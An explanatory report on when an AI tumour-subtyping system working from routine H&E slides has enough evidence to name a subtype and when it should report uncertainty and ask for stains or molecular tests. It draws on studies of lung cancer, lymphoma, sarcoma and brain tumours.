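# When an AI system should withhold a tumour subtype and ask for further tests

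## How tumours are diagnosed and why look-alikes cause errors

A pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue, identifies most tumours by examining a thin stained slice under a microscope. The diagnosis can name a broad family, such as non-small-cell lung carcinoma, or a specific subtype within it, such as adenocarcinoma of the lung. Oncologists increasingly choose drugs by subtype. AI systems can now name subtypes from a digital scan of the slide, and in some comparisons they have outperformed specialists. But certain tumours look so similar on the routine slide that pathologists can tell them apart only with further laboratory tests, and an AI system given only the slide has no better evidence. It should then withhold the subtype and ask for the test that would distinguish them.

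This report uses one invented case throughout. A patient has a mass in the lung, and a radiologist takes a small needle biopsy. The tumour is a poorly differentiated carcinoma, meaning its cells have lost most of the features of the tissue they grew from. An AI model analyses the scanned slide and gives a probability of 0.62 to adenocarcinoma, 0.33 to squamous cell carcinoma and 0.05 to anything else.

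### From biopsy to signed report

The needle removes a core of tissue about a millimetre wide. A technician fixes it in formalin, embeds it in paraffin wax, shaves off a very thin section and stains it with two dyes. Haematoxylin turns the cell nuclei blue-purple and eosin turns most of the rest pink, so laboratories call the result an H&E slide. It shows the size and shape of the cells and how they are arranged. The slide is usually ready the next day, and making it is the cheapest step. A scanner can then turn it into a whole-slide image, which the AI systems discussed here use as input.

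If the H&E slide leaves a question open, the pathologist orders an ancillary test, meaning any further test used to settle the diagnosis. The most common is immunohistochemistry (IHC), in which a technician applies an antibody that sticks to one protein and a dye shows which cells make it. For lung tumours, a small panel of antibodies is often informative. *Diagnostic Utility of Immunohistochemistry in Lung Carcinoma Subtyping* recommends TTF-1 and napsin A as markers of adenocarcinoma and p40 as the marker of squamous carcinoma. IHC typically takes an extra day or two, and each antibody normally uses up a fresh tissue section and adds to the cost.

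Molecular tests examine DNA or RNA. In fluorescence in situ hybridisation (FISH), glowing probes show under the microscope whether a gene has broken, moved or multiplied. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies one chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough for a machine to detect. Sequencing reads many genes at once. FISH and PCR commonly take days, and sequencing takes one to three weeks. The tests can cost from hundreds to thousands of dollars, and times and prices vary a good deal between countries and laboratories.

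Molecular tests also need more tissue. *The Impact of Expert Pathology Review and Molecular Diagnostics* (Kokkali, Boukovinas and colleagues, 2024), a Greek study of sarcomas (cancers of bone and soft tissue), used four 10-micrometre sections from each biopsy for RNA sequencing, as much depth as thirteen ordinary 3-micrometre slides. Even so, 17 of the 110 samples sent for molecular testing yielded too little RNA to sequence. Lung biopsies present the same problem, because the patient may need gene tests to choose a drug as well as stains to name the tumour. *Characterization of Nonsmall Cell Lung Carcinoma in Limited Biopsy Samples* advises against panels of three or four antibodies because they would often leave no tissue for the gene tests.

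Pathologists use DNA methylation profiling mainly for brain tumours. It measures small chemical tags on the DNA, whose pattern reflects the kind of cell a tumour came from. A laboratory extracts the DNA, measures the tags across the genome and feeds the result to a classifier. Epignostix's *CNS Tumor Methylation Classifier* (2025) distinguishes 184 subclasses of brain and spinal tumour and needs a sample in which at least half the cells are tumour cells. Its makers cite an evaluation by Capper and colleagues (2018) in which profiling changed the diagnosis in up to 12% of prospective cases.

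Finally, the pathologist considers the slide, test results and clinical history together and signs a report. Before signing, the pathologist sends difficult cases to a specialist. In Lymphopath, a French network that reviews suspected lymphomas (cancers of immune cells), expert review took eight days on average.

### Why different tumours look alike

Poor differentiation is the cause in the lung example. A typical adenocarcinoma forms glands or mucus and a typical squamous carcinoma forms keratin, the protein of skin and hair. When the cells do neither, both tumours can appear as sheets of large abnormal cells. (The formal criteria come in the next section.)

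Small samples make this worse, since a needle can miss the one area where glands survive. For lymph nodes, Deng, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Misdiagnosis analysis of 2291 cases of haematolymphoid neoplasms*, prefer removing the whole node or, failing that, taking at least three cores with a needle no thinner than 18 gauge. However, Bowen and colleagues (2014), in *Lymphoma diagnosis at an academic centre*, found that second reviewers made major changes to 17.9% of diagnoses from surgically excised samples but only 9.6% of those from smaller ones. Doctors may send different cases for each kind of biopsy, or pathologists may commit themselves less on a small sample. The figures don't show why the rates differ, but they do count against the assumption that smaller samples always lead to more wrong diagnoses.

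Follicular lymphoma and follicular hyperplasia, a harmless reaction, both fill a lymph node with round nodules. A stain for the protein Bcl2 separates most cases, but about 10% remain difficult after staining, according to Syrykh, Abreu and colleagues (2020) in *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning*. Burkitt lymphoma, a very fast-growing type, is even harder to tell from similar lymphomas. The evidence tables behind *Haematological Cancers*, a guideline from the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, describe an Indian experiment in which 14 pathologists independently diagnosed 25 cases. They were right in 37% of readings from appearance alone and in 46% with antibody staining (IHC) added. With IHC, accuracy rose from about 42% to 67% among the three lymphoma specialists but stayed near a third among the seven general pathologists.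 After a meeting the group reached 96%, but the "correct" answer was the consensus of that same meeting, so this figure partly measures the group's agreement with itself.

Finally, some tumour types are defined by molecular changes. The 2020 World Health Organization classification includes sarcomas that only molecular methods can diagnose, among them tumours in which an *NTRK* gene has fused with another gene. Deng and colleagues' series included six aggressive B-cell lymphomas whose definition requires rearrangements in two or more named genes. The referring hospitals had missed five of them because they had not tested for the rearrangements with FISH. An H&E slide may suggest a change of this kind, but even an expert cannot confirm it from the slide alone.

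### What a wrong name does to treatment

Glioblastoma and primary central nervous system lymphoma are brain tumours that can look alike under the microscope but need different treatment. Glioblastoma arises from brain cells, and surgeons try to remove as much of it as they can. Primary central nervous system lymphoma arises from immune cells, and the preferred treatment is radiation and chemotherapy with the tumour left in place. Pathologists often have to tell the two apart during the operation. Pesheva explains in *AI Distinguishes Glioblastoma From Look-Alike Cancers During Surgery* that they then work from a frozen section, a piece of tissue that a technician freezes and cuts in about 15 minutes. This process somewhat distorts the cells. A fuller examination follows over the next few days. Kun-Hsing Yu, who led the work on PICTURE (an AI system for this pair, discussed under "Measuring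 how sure the system is"), estimates that the fuller examination changes the initial diagnosis in about 1 case in 20. By then, the surgeon may have already removed brain tissue because of a wrong glioblastoma diagnosis, which cannot be undone.

The danger of mistaking one lung cancer subtype for another became clear only when new drugs arrived. As late as 2002, according to *Non-small cell lung cancer treatment (r)evolution*, pathologists only had to separate small-cell from non-small-cell lung cancer, because all non-small-cell cancers were treated the same way. A randomised phase II trial then tested bevacizumab, a drug that blocks the growth of blood vessels. Of the 66 patients who received it with chemotherapy, six had severe bleeding, mostly coughing up blood, and four of them died of it. Patients with squamous tumours had a higher risk of bleeding, and the later phase III trial excluded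 them.

Chemotherapy also came to depend on subtype. *Phase II study of pemetrexed and carboplatin plus bevacizumab* summarises a phase III comparison in which cisplatin with pemetrexed gave longer survival than cisplatin with gemcitabine in adenocarcinoma and large-cell carcinoma, but not in squamous carcinoma. A patient whose squamous tumour is misdiagnosed as adenocarcinoma may therefore receive a dangerous drug and a less suitable one. If an adenocarcinoma is mistaken for squamous carcinoma, the patient may miss a better drug, and perhaps also the gene tests that lead to targeted treatment, since targeted drugs have little or no role in squamous disease.

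If the probabilities for the example biopsy are correct, a report that reads only "adenocarcinoma" would be wrong for 38 of every 100 such patients, 33 of whom would have squamous carcinoma.

### How often the first diagnosis changes

The largest body of evidence comes from lymphoma. In *Impact of Expert Pathologic Review of Lymphoma Diagnosis*, Laurent, Baron and colleagues (2017) compared referring and expert diagnoses for 31,910 patients in the Lymphopath network between 2010 and 2013. Experts reviewed the cases prospectively, before treatment, and changed 19.7% of the diagnoses. A haematologist judged that the change could affect care for 17.4% of all patients.

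Experts made a major change in 3.7% of cases where the referring pathologist had signed a formal diagnosis, and in 37.8% of cases where the pathologist had sent a provisional diagnosis and asked for a second opinion. Some of this gap must reflect harder cases and laboratories without the right tests, but the pathologists' doubt was clearly informative, since about seven in eight major changes were in cases where they had asked for a second opinion. To be useful, an AI system would need to identify doubtful diagnoses about as well as these pathologists did.

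The rates in these studies also depend on what counts as a change. In 2,303 of the 5,553 major changes, the referring pathologist had written "unclassified lymphoma" and the expert supplied the subtype. Those pathologists had withheld a subtype rather than named a wrong one. Without these cases, the rate of major changes falls from 17.4% to about 10%. A British review by Proctor and colleagues (2011), which *Haematological Cancers* summarises, shows a similar pattern. It found discordance in 27.4% of samples (513 of 1,873). When the reviewers assessed 350 of the discordant diagnoses for their effect on treatment, 39 would have led to a significant change, while 175 had been too vague or out of date to treat from safely.

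Results from other reviews vary widely, mostly because the reviews select patients differently. LaCasce, Kho and colleagues (2008), in *Comparison of referring and final pathology for patients with non-Hodgkin's lymphoma*, counted only five common B-cell types, which are among the easier to diagnose. Deng and colleagues received consultation cases from nearly 600 Chinese hospitals, many of which lacked FISH or a full set of antibodies. Matasar, Shi and colleagues (2012), in *Expert second-opinion pathology review of lymphoma*, compared diagnoses at one American cancer centre in 2001 and 2006, after a new international classification had had time to become established, and found no significant improvement.

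The clearest test of what molecular methods add to sarcoma diagnosis is GENSARC, a prospective study by Italiano and colleagues at 32 French centres, described in *Advances in sarcoma diagnostics and treatment*. Specialist sarcoma pathologists had to give a diagnosis, say how certain they were and list alternatives before the molecular results came back.

| Review | Cases | Diagnosis changed | Change that could affect care |
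|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphoma, expert review: Laurent and colleagues | 31,910 | 19.7% | 17.4% |
| Lymphoma, expert review: Bowen and colleagues | 1,010 | 14.8% (major changes only) | 12.9% |
| Lymphoma, expert review: Matasar and colleagues | 365 in 2001; 354 in 2006 | 17.8%; 16.4% (major changes only) | the same, by definition |
| Lymphoma, expert review: LaCasce and colleagues | 731 | 6% | 5% |
| Lymphoma and related disease, expert review: Deng and colleagues | 2,291 | 39.8% | no figure |
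| Sarcoma, expert review: Kokkali and colleagues | 119 | 31.1% | 14.2% |
| Sarcoma, molecular tests after expert review: Kokkali and colleagues | 110 | 26.4% | 10.9% |
| Sarcoma, molecular tests after expert review: GENSARC | 384 | 14% | 12% (care or prognosis) |

These numbers include two kinds of error, and an AI system can help much more with one than with the other. In most of the cases where LaCasce and colleagues found a change to an apparently final diagnosis, the specialists had interpreted the same material differently without running new tests. A better reader of slides, human or machine, can fix that kind of error. The errors in GENSARC took a gene test to correct. A specialist had already studied the tissue, but the diagnosis was still wrong or incomplete in about one in seven cases.

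That rate should not be applied to all sarcomas. GENSARC enrolled only patients suspected of having one of six types, each with a known genetic signature, so a molecular test was unusually likely to be decisive. Nakata, Ennishi and colleagues found in *Real‐World Data of Comprehensive Cancer Genomic Profiling Tests* that gene panels used in routine Japanese practice infrequently detected a fusion that changed the diagnosis. A system that asked for sequencing on every sarcoma would use a lot of tissue and money for a modest benefit.

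### How a slide classifier arrives at a name

A whole-slide image can measure 100,000 pixels across, too large for a neural network to process in one pass. Software therefore cuts it into small square tiles and discards those showing only blank glass. In most recent systems, a pretrained image model then converts each tile into a list of several hundred or more numbers that summarise its appearance. This model is a neural network that has already been trained on a very large number of tissue tiles, mostly without diagnostic labels.

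The next step, pooling, merges the tiles into one description of the slide. The simplest method is to average them. Attention pooling instead learns a weight $a_i$ for each tile and computes

$$h = \sum_i a_i h_i, \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1,$$

where $h_i$ is the list of numbers for tile $i$. Tiles full of tumour can then count for more than tiles of scar or blood. A small needle biopsy supplies few tiles to begin with, so a handful of them may decide the result.

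A last layer turns $h$ into one score $z_k$ for each diagnosis on a list that the developers fixed before training. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Scores of 2.52 for adenocarcinoma, 1.89 for squamous carcinoma and 0 for anything else give the example's probabilities of 0.62, 0.33 and 0.05. These probabilities always sum to 1, so some diagnosis always ranks first. They depend only on the differences between scores, so subtracting 8 from all three, as might happen with a slide that fits every category badly, leaves them unchanged. Adding an "anything else" category helps only to a limited extent, because the model learns it from whichever odd cases the developers collected.

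Syrykh and colleagues trained networks on 378 lymph nodes to separate follicular lymphoma from follicular hyperplasia, scoring 100 to 1,000 tiles per slide and averaging the results. The networks classified 91% of test tiles correctly. At slide level, the area under the curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation) was between 0.92 and 0.99, depending on magnification. When given slides of other diseases, the networks still assigned each one to follicular lymphoma or follicular hyperplasia, the only two answers available.

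The model's confidence is its top probability, here 0.62. A later section covers calibration, which is whether answers given at 0.62 are right 62% of the time. Even a well-calibrated 0.62 may reflect very little information from the slide. Among the 97 lung tumours in *Diagnostic Utility of Immunohistochemistry in Lung Carcinoma Subtyping*, 57.7% were adenocarcinoma and 34.0% squamous carcinoma, so somebody who knew only that the biopsy came from a lung tumour could have given nearly the same odds as the model. This comparison is rough because the series comes from a single centre and few of its tumours were poorly differentiated.

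## Deciding which diagnoses the routine slide can support

The developers of a slide classifier can decide in advance, for each diagnosis on its fixed list, whether an H&E slide could ever settle it. The answer depends on how pathologists define each tumour type, so a higher confidence score does not change it.

### Essential and desirable criteria

Most pathologists follow the World Health Organization (WHO) classification, which has separate volumes for different parts of the body. The current edition lists essential and desirable criteria for each tumour type. *Pediatric brain tumors*, a guide for neuropathologists, explains that a tumour must meet the essential criteria to receive the diagnosis, while desirable criteria support it but are not required. A list may require all of its essential criteria or accept alternatives, so two tumours can receive the same diagnosis based on different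 findings.

Some tumour types can be diagnosed by microscopy alone. According to *The new WHO classification of jaw tumours*, most jaw lesions still require no molecular test, although the pathologist also needs the clinical history and imaging for fibro-osseous lesions. Hybrid nerve sheath tumours, which combine two benign types, neurofibroma and schwannoma, also need only microscopy. *Foundation artificial intelligence models enable high-accuracy diagnostic differentiation of hybrid neurofibroma/schwannoma* describes the WHO's essential criteria for them as too limited and sets out five of its own. For instance, both parts must lie within one lesion, and each must meet the usual criteria for its type. A pathologist or a model can check such points on the slide.

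For other types, a molecular result is essential. Diffuse gliomas are brain tumours whose cells spread through the surrounding tissue. According to *Updates on the WHO diagnosis of IDH-mutant glioma*, diagnosing either of the two main types with a mutated *IDH* gene, astrocytoma and oligodendroglioma, requires both a diffusely infiltrating glioma on the slide and a mutation at a known hotspot in *IDH1* or *IDH2*. Oligodendroglioma must also have lost chromosome arms 1p and 19q. The laboratory may skip the *IDH* test for oligodendroglioma if methylation profiling unequivocally assigns the tumour to that class.

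Since 2021, the routine slide alone has not been enough to diagnose glioblastoma. *Reclassification of Glioblastoma Multiforme According to the 2021 World Health Organization Classification* explains that pathologists used to diagnose it by appearance alone, from features such as abnormal tufts of blood vessels and dead areas with tumour cells crowded around them. They must now also show that the *IDH* and histone H3 genes are unmutated. A tumour that looks identical but has an *IDH* mutation is a grade 4 astrocytoma.

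The routine slide can also make a tumour look lower-grade than it is. *The Consortium to Inform Molecular and Practical Approaches to CNS Tumor Taxonomy*, from the International Society of Neuropathology, summarises the work of cIMPACT-NOW, a group of specialists who prepare changes to the brain tumour classification. On their advice, the WHO now classifies some *IDH*-unmutated gliomas that look lower-grade as glioblastoma if they have certain molecular changes, such as extra copies of the *EGFR* gene. The group has since urged caution when the only such change is a mutation in the *TERT* promoter.

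An essential molecular criterion does not always require an expensive test. In 2018 cIMPACT-NOW advised that when a glioma looks astrocytic and has an *IDH* mutation, pathologists can skip the slower 1p/19q chromosome test if the tumour nuclei have lost the protein ATRX or stain strongly for p53. Both findings come from antibody stains, which still measure the tumour's own molecules.

Sarcomas made of small round cells show why developers cannot consider one type's criteria in isolation. *NTRK Fusions Detection in Paediatric Sarcomas to Expand the Morphological Spectrum*, a study of children's sarcomas, applied the 2020 WHO criteria. For Ewing sarcoma, it required small round cells and a positive stain for the protein CD99, and treated the typical gene fusion as desirable in selected cases. A pathologist could therefore, in principle, diagnose Ewing sarcoma without a gene test. For *CIC*-rearranged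 sarcoma, a rarer look-alike, the study required proof of the rearrangement.

But *CIC*-rearranged tumours can also stain for CD99, and they are more dangerous. Shulman, Whittle and colleagues (2022), in *An international working group consensus report for the prioritization of molecular biomarkers*, cite a series of 115 patients in which five-year survival was 43% with *CIC*-rearranged sarcoma and 77% with Ewing sarcoma. They add that neither appearance nor standard FISH readily detects many of the variant fusions. If the slide cannot rule out a *CIC*-rearranged tumour, it cannot establish Ewing sarcoma, even if the Ewing criteria permit that diagnosis.

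### Labels for an unfinished diagnosis

Pathologists have two standard labels for a tumour they cannot assign to a specific type, and cIMPACT-NOW clarified the difference for brain tumours in 2018. "Not otherwise specified" (NOS) means that the information needed for a specific diagnosis is missing, because nobody ran the test or it failed. "Not elsewhere classified" (NEC) means that the tests worked but the results do not match any listed type.

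A system that has only the H&E slide can never justify an NEC diagnosis, because it has no test results that could conflict with the other findings. Even if the slide looks unusual and the system has low confidence in every diagnosis, the case remains NOS until the tests are done.

Lung pathologists use NOS more sparingly. *Diagnostics of lung diseases based on small specimens* advises them to write "non-small-cell carcinoma, NOS" only when they cannot classify the tumour precisely, ideally with a short comment. NOS would be premature as a final diagnosis for the example biopsy because nobody has tried the stains yet.

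The same guidance reserves some diagnoses for surgically removed tumours. A pathologist can diagnose adenosquamous carcinoma only if glandular and squamous areas each make up at least 10% of the tumour, which a core needle biopsy cannot establish. A developer's list should therefore have separate entries for biopsies and resections.

Brain tumour reports use layers to handle the delay between examining the slide and getting molecular results. The top line gives the integrated diagnosis, which combines all the evidence, and the lines below give the histological diagnosis (what the tissue looks like), the grade and the molecular findings. According to *Pediatric brain tumors*, the pathologist often issues a preliminary report with the histological diagnosis and grade, warns that molecular findings may change them, and completes the integrated line later.

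The layers can disagree, or the molecular layer can lack a result. In one published model report, the histological line reads "oligodendroglioma", but sequencing found a duplicated segment in the *FGFR1* gene, so the integrated diagnosis is a diffuse low-grade glioma of a different type. In another, the tissue is an ependymoma, but the DNA quality was too poor for sequencing and too little tissue remained for FISH, so the integrated line reads "supratentorial ependymoma, NOS" and the molecular line gives the reason.

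This format suits an AI system well because the system can propose the histological line and leave the integrated line open until the test results arrive. Other specialties could adopt it, and some already ask for part of it. For example, *Datasets for the reporting of primary tumour in bone* tells pathologists to state any limitation of the sample that prevents an optimal diagnosis.

### Seven groups of look-alikes

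In lung cancer, whether the routine slide is enough to identify the subtype varies between tumours of the same type. According to *Unlocking Precise Lung Cancer Detection Through Minimal Panel Immunostaining*, appearance alone is enough for well and moderately differentiated tumours, but poorly differentiated ones are often hard to classify without stains.

Patel and Adiga (2025), in *Evaluation of TTF-1, Napsin A, p40, and p63*, diagnosed 95 non-small-cell carcinomas, 92 of them small biopsies, from the H&E slide and then stained them. The stains changed the diagnosis from adenocarcinoma to squamous carcinoma in 6 of 35 cases, and from squamous carcinoma to adenocarcinoma in 8 of 57. Those eight tumours grew in solid sheets, and processing had created false bridges between their cells, which resemble a squamous feature. Patel and Adiga had almost no surgically removed tumours to check the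 stains against, so they used the stain results as the reference standard.

| Look-alike group | What the slide can support | What separates the members | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly differentiated lung carcinoma: adenocarcinoma or squamous | Non-small-cell carcinoma; the subtype only if glands, mucus or keratin are visible | Stains for TTF-1 and p40 | Patel and Adiga |
| Diffuse gliomas with and without an *IDH* mutation | Diffusely infiltrating glioma, with a provisional grade | *IDH* test, then 1p/19q or a substitute stain | *Updates on the WHO diagnosis of IDH-mutant glioma* |
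| Small round cell sarcomas: Ewing, *CIC*, *BCOR* and others | Round cell sarcoma, sometimes with a clue to the type | CD99 and other stains, then a test that identifies both fused genes | Shulman and colleagues |
| Follicular lymphoma and reactive follicles | A nodular growth of lymphoid cells; many typical cases | Bcl2 stain; about 10% remain difficult | Syrykh and colleagues |
| Renal oncocytoma (benign) and chromophobe renal carcinoma | A kidney tumour with pink, granular cells | CK7 stain, usually widespread in the carcinoma and limited to scattered cells in oncocytoma; chromosome tests if unclear | Textbook markers |
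| Spitz tumours and melanoma | A Spitz-like skin tumour; a typical benign one in a child | Tests for gene fusions and for changes that favour melanoma, such as loss of both *CDKN2A* copies | Textbook markers |
| Neurofibroma, schwannoma and the hybrid of both | The diagnosis itself, if the sample includes both parts | Architecture and the share of each part | *Foundation artificial intelligence models* |

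For most of these groups a simple test is enough in most cases, but round cell sarcomas are the exception. Shulman and colleagues report that standard FISH for the *EWSR1* gene gives a false negative in more than half of Ewing sarcomas with an *ERG* fusion, so a laboratory may have to sequence DNA or RNA.

Appearance can still help a pathologist decide which test to order first in this group. *Rare Primary Malignant Bone Sarcomas* notes that *BCOR* sarcomas often contain bland, short spindle cells and that *CIC* sarcomas can look predominantly epithelioid, with larger cells packed like those of a lining tissue.

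### Can a model stand in for the missing test?

Pathologists and AI developers disagree most over tumour types defined partly by a molecular change. One position is that nobody should name such a type without testing for the change. If "astrocytoma, IDH-mutant" means a glioma with an *IDH* mutation, a model that gives it a confidence of 0.95 is predicting a mutation in a gene that nobody has tested. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated, 1 in 20 patients with that score would lack the mutation, and the score would not identify them.

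Current practice with methylation profiling supports this position. A tumour's methylation pattern is measured from its own DNA and can indicate whether it probably has an *IDH* mutation. Guidance on brain tumours still rejects the pattern as a substitute for testing the gene when a drug or clinical trial requires a specific mutation. A tissue image is less direct evidence of a mutation than methylation is, so it should have to meet at least as high a standard.

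*Towards Development of a Standard Terminology of the World Health Organization Classification* found more than a dozen papers from 2021 alone suggesting that AI could replace conventional or molecular schemes for brain tumours. It argues that doctors should not adopt a method just because it has been published.

Others hold that models already infer molecular type from H&E well enough to act on. An important early example is DEPLOY, published in 2024. Its developers trained it on data from 1,796 patients to sort brain tumours into ten categories. It combines the predictions of three models. The first classifies the tumour directly from the slide. The second predicts the tumour's methylation values from the slide and uses them to classify it. The third uses only patient demographics.

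The developers tested DEPLOY on 2,156 patients from three other collections. For 1,407 of them, about two-thirds, DEPLOY rated one category clearly above the rest, with a prediction score above 0.39. It was right for 95% of these patients, and its balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for each category, was 91%.

Two features of DEPLOY limit what we can conclude from this result. Its second model computes methylation values from the slide, so these values cannot hold information about the tumour that the slide lacks, though training on thousands of measured values may help the model extract more of what is there. DEPLOY also has only ten categories, and it cannot name any of the 31 other tumour types found among its developers' own patients. Newer models such as Hetairos, described in a later section, cover far more types.

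Some mutations are also easier to predict from the slide than others. In gastrointestinal stromal tumours, sarcomas of the gut wall, *Deep Learning Predicts Mutations and Outcomes in Gastrointestinal Stromal Tumors* reports an area under the curve at outside hospitals of 0.96 for mutations in *PDGFRA* and 0.87 for mutations in *KIT*. The model was only moderately good at identifying mutations in exon 9, one part of *KIT*, and tumours with neither gene mutated.

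In bowel cancer, the routine slide also supports some predictions better than others. *Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer* cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies in which slide-based models detected microsatellite instability (MSI), a sign of faulty DNA repair, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.86. The same review rates prediction of *KRAS*, *NRAS* and *PIK3CA* mutations as clinically insufficient.

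Even for MSI, a diagnosis based on the models alone would often be wrong, though a laboratory could reasonably use them to decide whom to test first. Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients have MSI, a typical share. The models would detect 135 of them but also flag 119 patients who do not have it, so only 135 of the 254 positive results would be right. Of the 746 negative results, 15 would be wrong.

The case for using models is strongest where laboratories cannot run methylation tests. *Hetairos is a histology-based artificial intelligence model for predicting central nervous system* (2026) notes that a substantial part of the world's population has no access to methylation equipment because of its cost. In those places, the realistic alternative to the model is a pathologist reading the same H&E slide, and withholding the model's opinion could leave the patient worse off.

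This is a good argument for giving the opinion but a weaker one for presenting it as a diagnosis, because a hospital without the test cannot tell whether the model is failing on the hospital's patients, who may differ from those in the training data. In the bowel cancer study described next, three-quarters of the patients were White and 33 of 1,912 were Asian.

### What slide-based predictors detect

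The dispute is partly about whether a model detects the molecular change itself or something that usually accompanies it. Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Assessing genotype–phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*. They trained one model to predict many genetic changes at once, using H&E slides from 731 patients with bowel cancer, and tested it on 645 other patients from two separate cohorts. The area under the curve was 0.93 for MSI, 0.86 for *RNF43* mutations, 0.78 for *BRAF* and 0.65 for *KRAS*.

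Tumours with MSI have a recognisable look, often growing in sheets, producing mucus and attracting many immune cells. They are also more likely than other bowel cancers to carry *BRAF* and *RNF43* mutations, and less likely to carry *KRAS* mutations. Gustav and colleagues therefore grouped the test patients by both MSI status and mutation status.

The *BRAF* predictions largely followed the appearance of MSI on the slide. Scores tended to be high in tumours with MSI but no *BRAF* mutation, and low in tumours with the mutation but no MSI. Among patients without MSI, the area under the curve was only 0.60 to 0.70. Dropping MSI from the training targets changed little, as expected, since the images still showed the appearance of MSI.

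Simple arithmetic shows how a model can score well this way. Imagine 1,000 patients, 150 with MSI, and suppose that 75 of those 150 have a *BRAF* mutation, against 50 of the other 850. Now take a detector that recognises MSI perfectly and knows nothing about *BRAF*. If it calls every MSI tumour *BRAF*-mutated, it finds 75 of the 125 mutated tumours (sensitivity 0.60) and clears 800 of the 875 unmutated ones (specificity 0.914). For a detector with only two outputs,

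$$\text{area under the curve} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}}{2} = \frac{0.60 + 0.914}{2} \approx 0.76.$$

That is close to the real model's 0.78. Among patients without MSI, however, this detector would score 0.5, no better than chance. The real model did somewhat better, so it had learned at least a little about the mutations themselves.

Gustav and colleagues call the MSI-associated appearance an integrated phenotype rather than a confounder, because MSI and the accompanying mutations arise together and shape the tissue together. This is reasonable as biology, but the worry remains for a system that must decide about one patient. The prediction is least reliable for patients whose tumours do not follow the usual association. A test would be most valuable for these patients, and the model's score would not identify them.

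Similar problems occur in other cancers. *Deep learning-based radiomics and pathomics for decoding tumor microenvironment* describes a stomach cancer model that detects tumours with either MSI or Epstein-Barr virus infection as a single group. Its area under the curve was 0.947 on the developers' own patients and 0.870 elsewhere. The model appeared to rely on dense immune cells within the tumour, which both kinds share. This feature may be enough to find the combined group, but it cannot distinguish a virus-driven tumour from one with faulty DNA repair.

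*Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* describes a model that classified most patches of mucus-producing breast tumours as hormone-receptor negative, although such tumours are mostly positive. The researchers suspected that the training data included too few of these tumours.

A baseline that uses only the tumour type can help show how much a model learns from the slide. In *Predicting Mutational Signature Exposures from H&E Whole Slide Images* (2026), researchers trained a model on 7,063 tumours of 29 types to predict mutational signatures, the patterns that causes such as tobacco smoke or faulty repair leave in DNA. The model identified the dominant causes more accurately than such a baseline in 19 of the 29 types, but not in the other ten. The researchers interpret its successes as detection of tissue features associated with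 the causes.

Identifying the features a classifier uses is harder and less dependable than testing it within the look-alike group. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) generates written descriptions of the tissue that drives a classifier. For *TP53* mutations in bowel cancer (area under the curve 0.741), the description mentions fat, dead tissue and scar-like stroma, none of which is a tumour cell. For one kidney cancer gene, it mentions sebaceous differentiation, a feature of skin glands. These descriptions are hypotheses, and the odd ones may reflect errors in the method that generates them. Still, they show that developers are far from being able to confirm, by inspecting a classifier, that it detects the mutation.

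### Where the training labels come from

A model learns to reproduce the label its developers attached to each slide. That label may be a pathologist's opinion from the H&E slide, a diagnosis made with additional stains, or a molecular result, and the choice limits what the model can learn.

With H&E opinions as labels, the model's probability is an estimate of what a pathologist would have called the slide. Patel and Adiga's figures give a rough idea of the gap. If the stains were right, their pathologists had labelled 29 of 37 true adenocarcinomas correctly (0.78) and had called 6 of 55 true squamous carcinomas adenocarcinoma (0.11). Let $q$ be the true probability that a given slide shows adenocarcinoma. A model that learned these labels perfectly would report

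$$0.78\,q + 0.11\,(1 - q).$$

For a tumour with $q = 0.90$, the result is 0.72. The calculation assumes the same error rates on every slide, but poorly differentiated tumours surely produce more errors. A test set labelled in the same way would hide the problem, because the model's answers would match the labels even where the labels are wrong.

Stains and molecular tests make better labels for tumour types that depend on them, but they can give conflicting results. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* lists several sources for MSI labels, including protein stains, PCR, sequencing and clinical reports. It cites one study in which a model's weaker agreement with PCR may have reflected a real biological difference between two laboratory tests. Developers should therefore state which test supplied the labels and what they did when tests conflicted.

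Methylation labels have their own weakness because they come from another classifier. Users of the standard brain tumour classifier set its acceptance threshold at 0.84 or 0.90 and should probably discard suggestions that score below 0.50. If developers keep only the tumours above the threshold, the slide model never trains on the ambiguous ones, and its test results exclude them too.

Many tumours labelled "glioblastoma" before 2021 were never tested for *IDH* mutations, and some would now be classified as grade 4 astrocytoma. A model trained on slides with these labels learns the old definition. Developers can relabel the slides only if the laboratory kept tissue to test.

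A pathologist's opinion from the H&E slide is the right label when a tumour type is defined by its appearance. At least two pathologists examined each hybrid nerve sheath tumour sample before the researchers selected it, and no gene test could have given a better diagnosis. The reliability of these diagnoses depends on how consistently pathologists apply the criteria.

### A rule for sorting tumour types

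A developer can sort tumour types into three classes in advance for an AI system, adapting a scheme from 2014. *International Society of Neuropathology‐Haarlem Consensus Guidelines for Nervous System Tumor Classification* recommended that WHO working groups decide, for each tumour, whether molecular testing was required, suggested, or of no clear use, in which case the diagnosis would remain histological.

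| Class | When it applies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| May be named | The slide can show every essential criterion and exclude the look-alikes | Lung carcinoma with clear glands or keratin; hybrid nerve sheath tumour with both parts in the sample |
| May be named as probable | A stain or molecular test is essential, but good evidence shows that the slide predicts its result | Poorly differentiated lung adenocarcinoma or squamous carcinoma; common *IDH*-mutant gliomas |
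| Never from H&E alone | A stain or molecular test is essential, and such evidence is missing | *CIC*-rearranged sarcoma; *NTRK*-fused sarcoma; lymphomas that require rearrangements in two or more genes |

For the middle class of diagnoses, good evidence means a study that takes its labels from the defining test, evaluates the model on patients from hospitals that did not supply training data, and measures accuracy within the look-alike group. A model that easily separates gliomas from meningiomas can have high overall accuracy and still do no better than chance at telling two types of glioma apart. A "probable" diagnosis always comes with a request for the defining test, and it never justifies a drug that depends on a particular mutation.

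The class of a diagnosis also determines how the system can use its confidence score. In the top class, the system can name the subtype if its confidence is high. In the middle class, it can call the subtype only "probable", even at a confidence of 0.99. In the bottom class, it gives the tumour family and asks for the further test, whatever the score.

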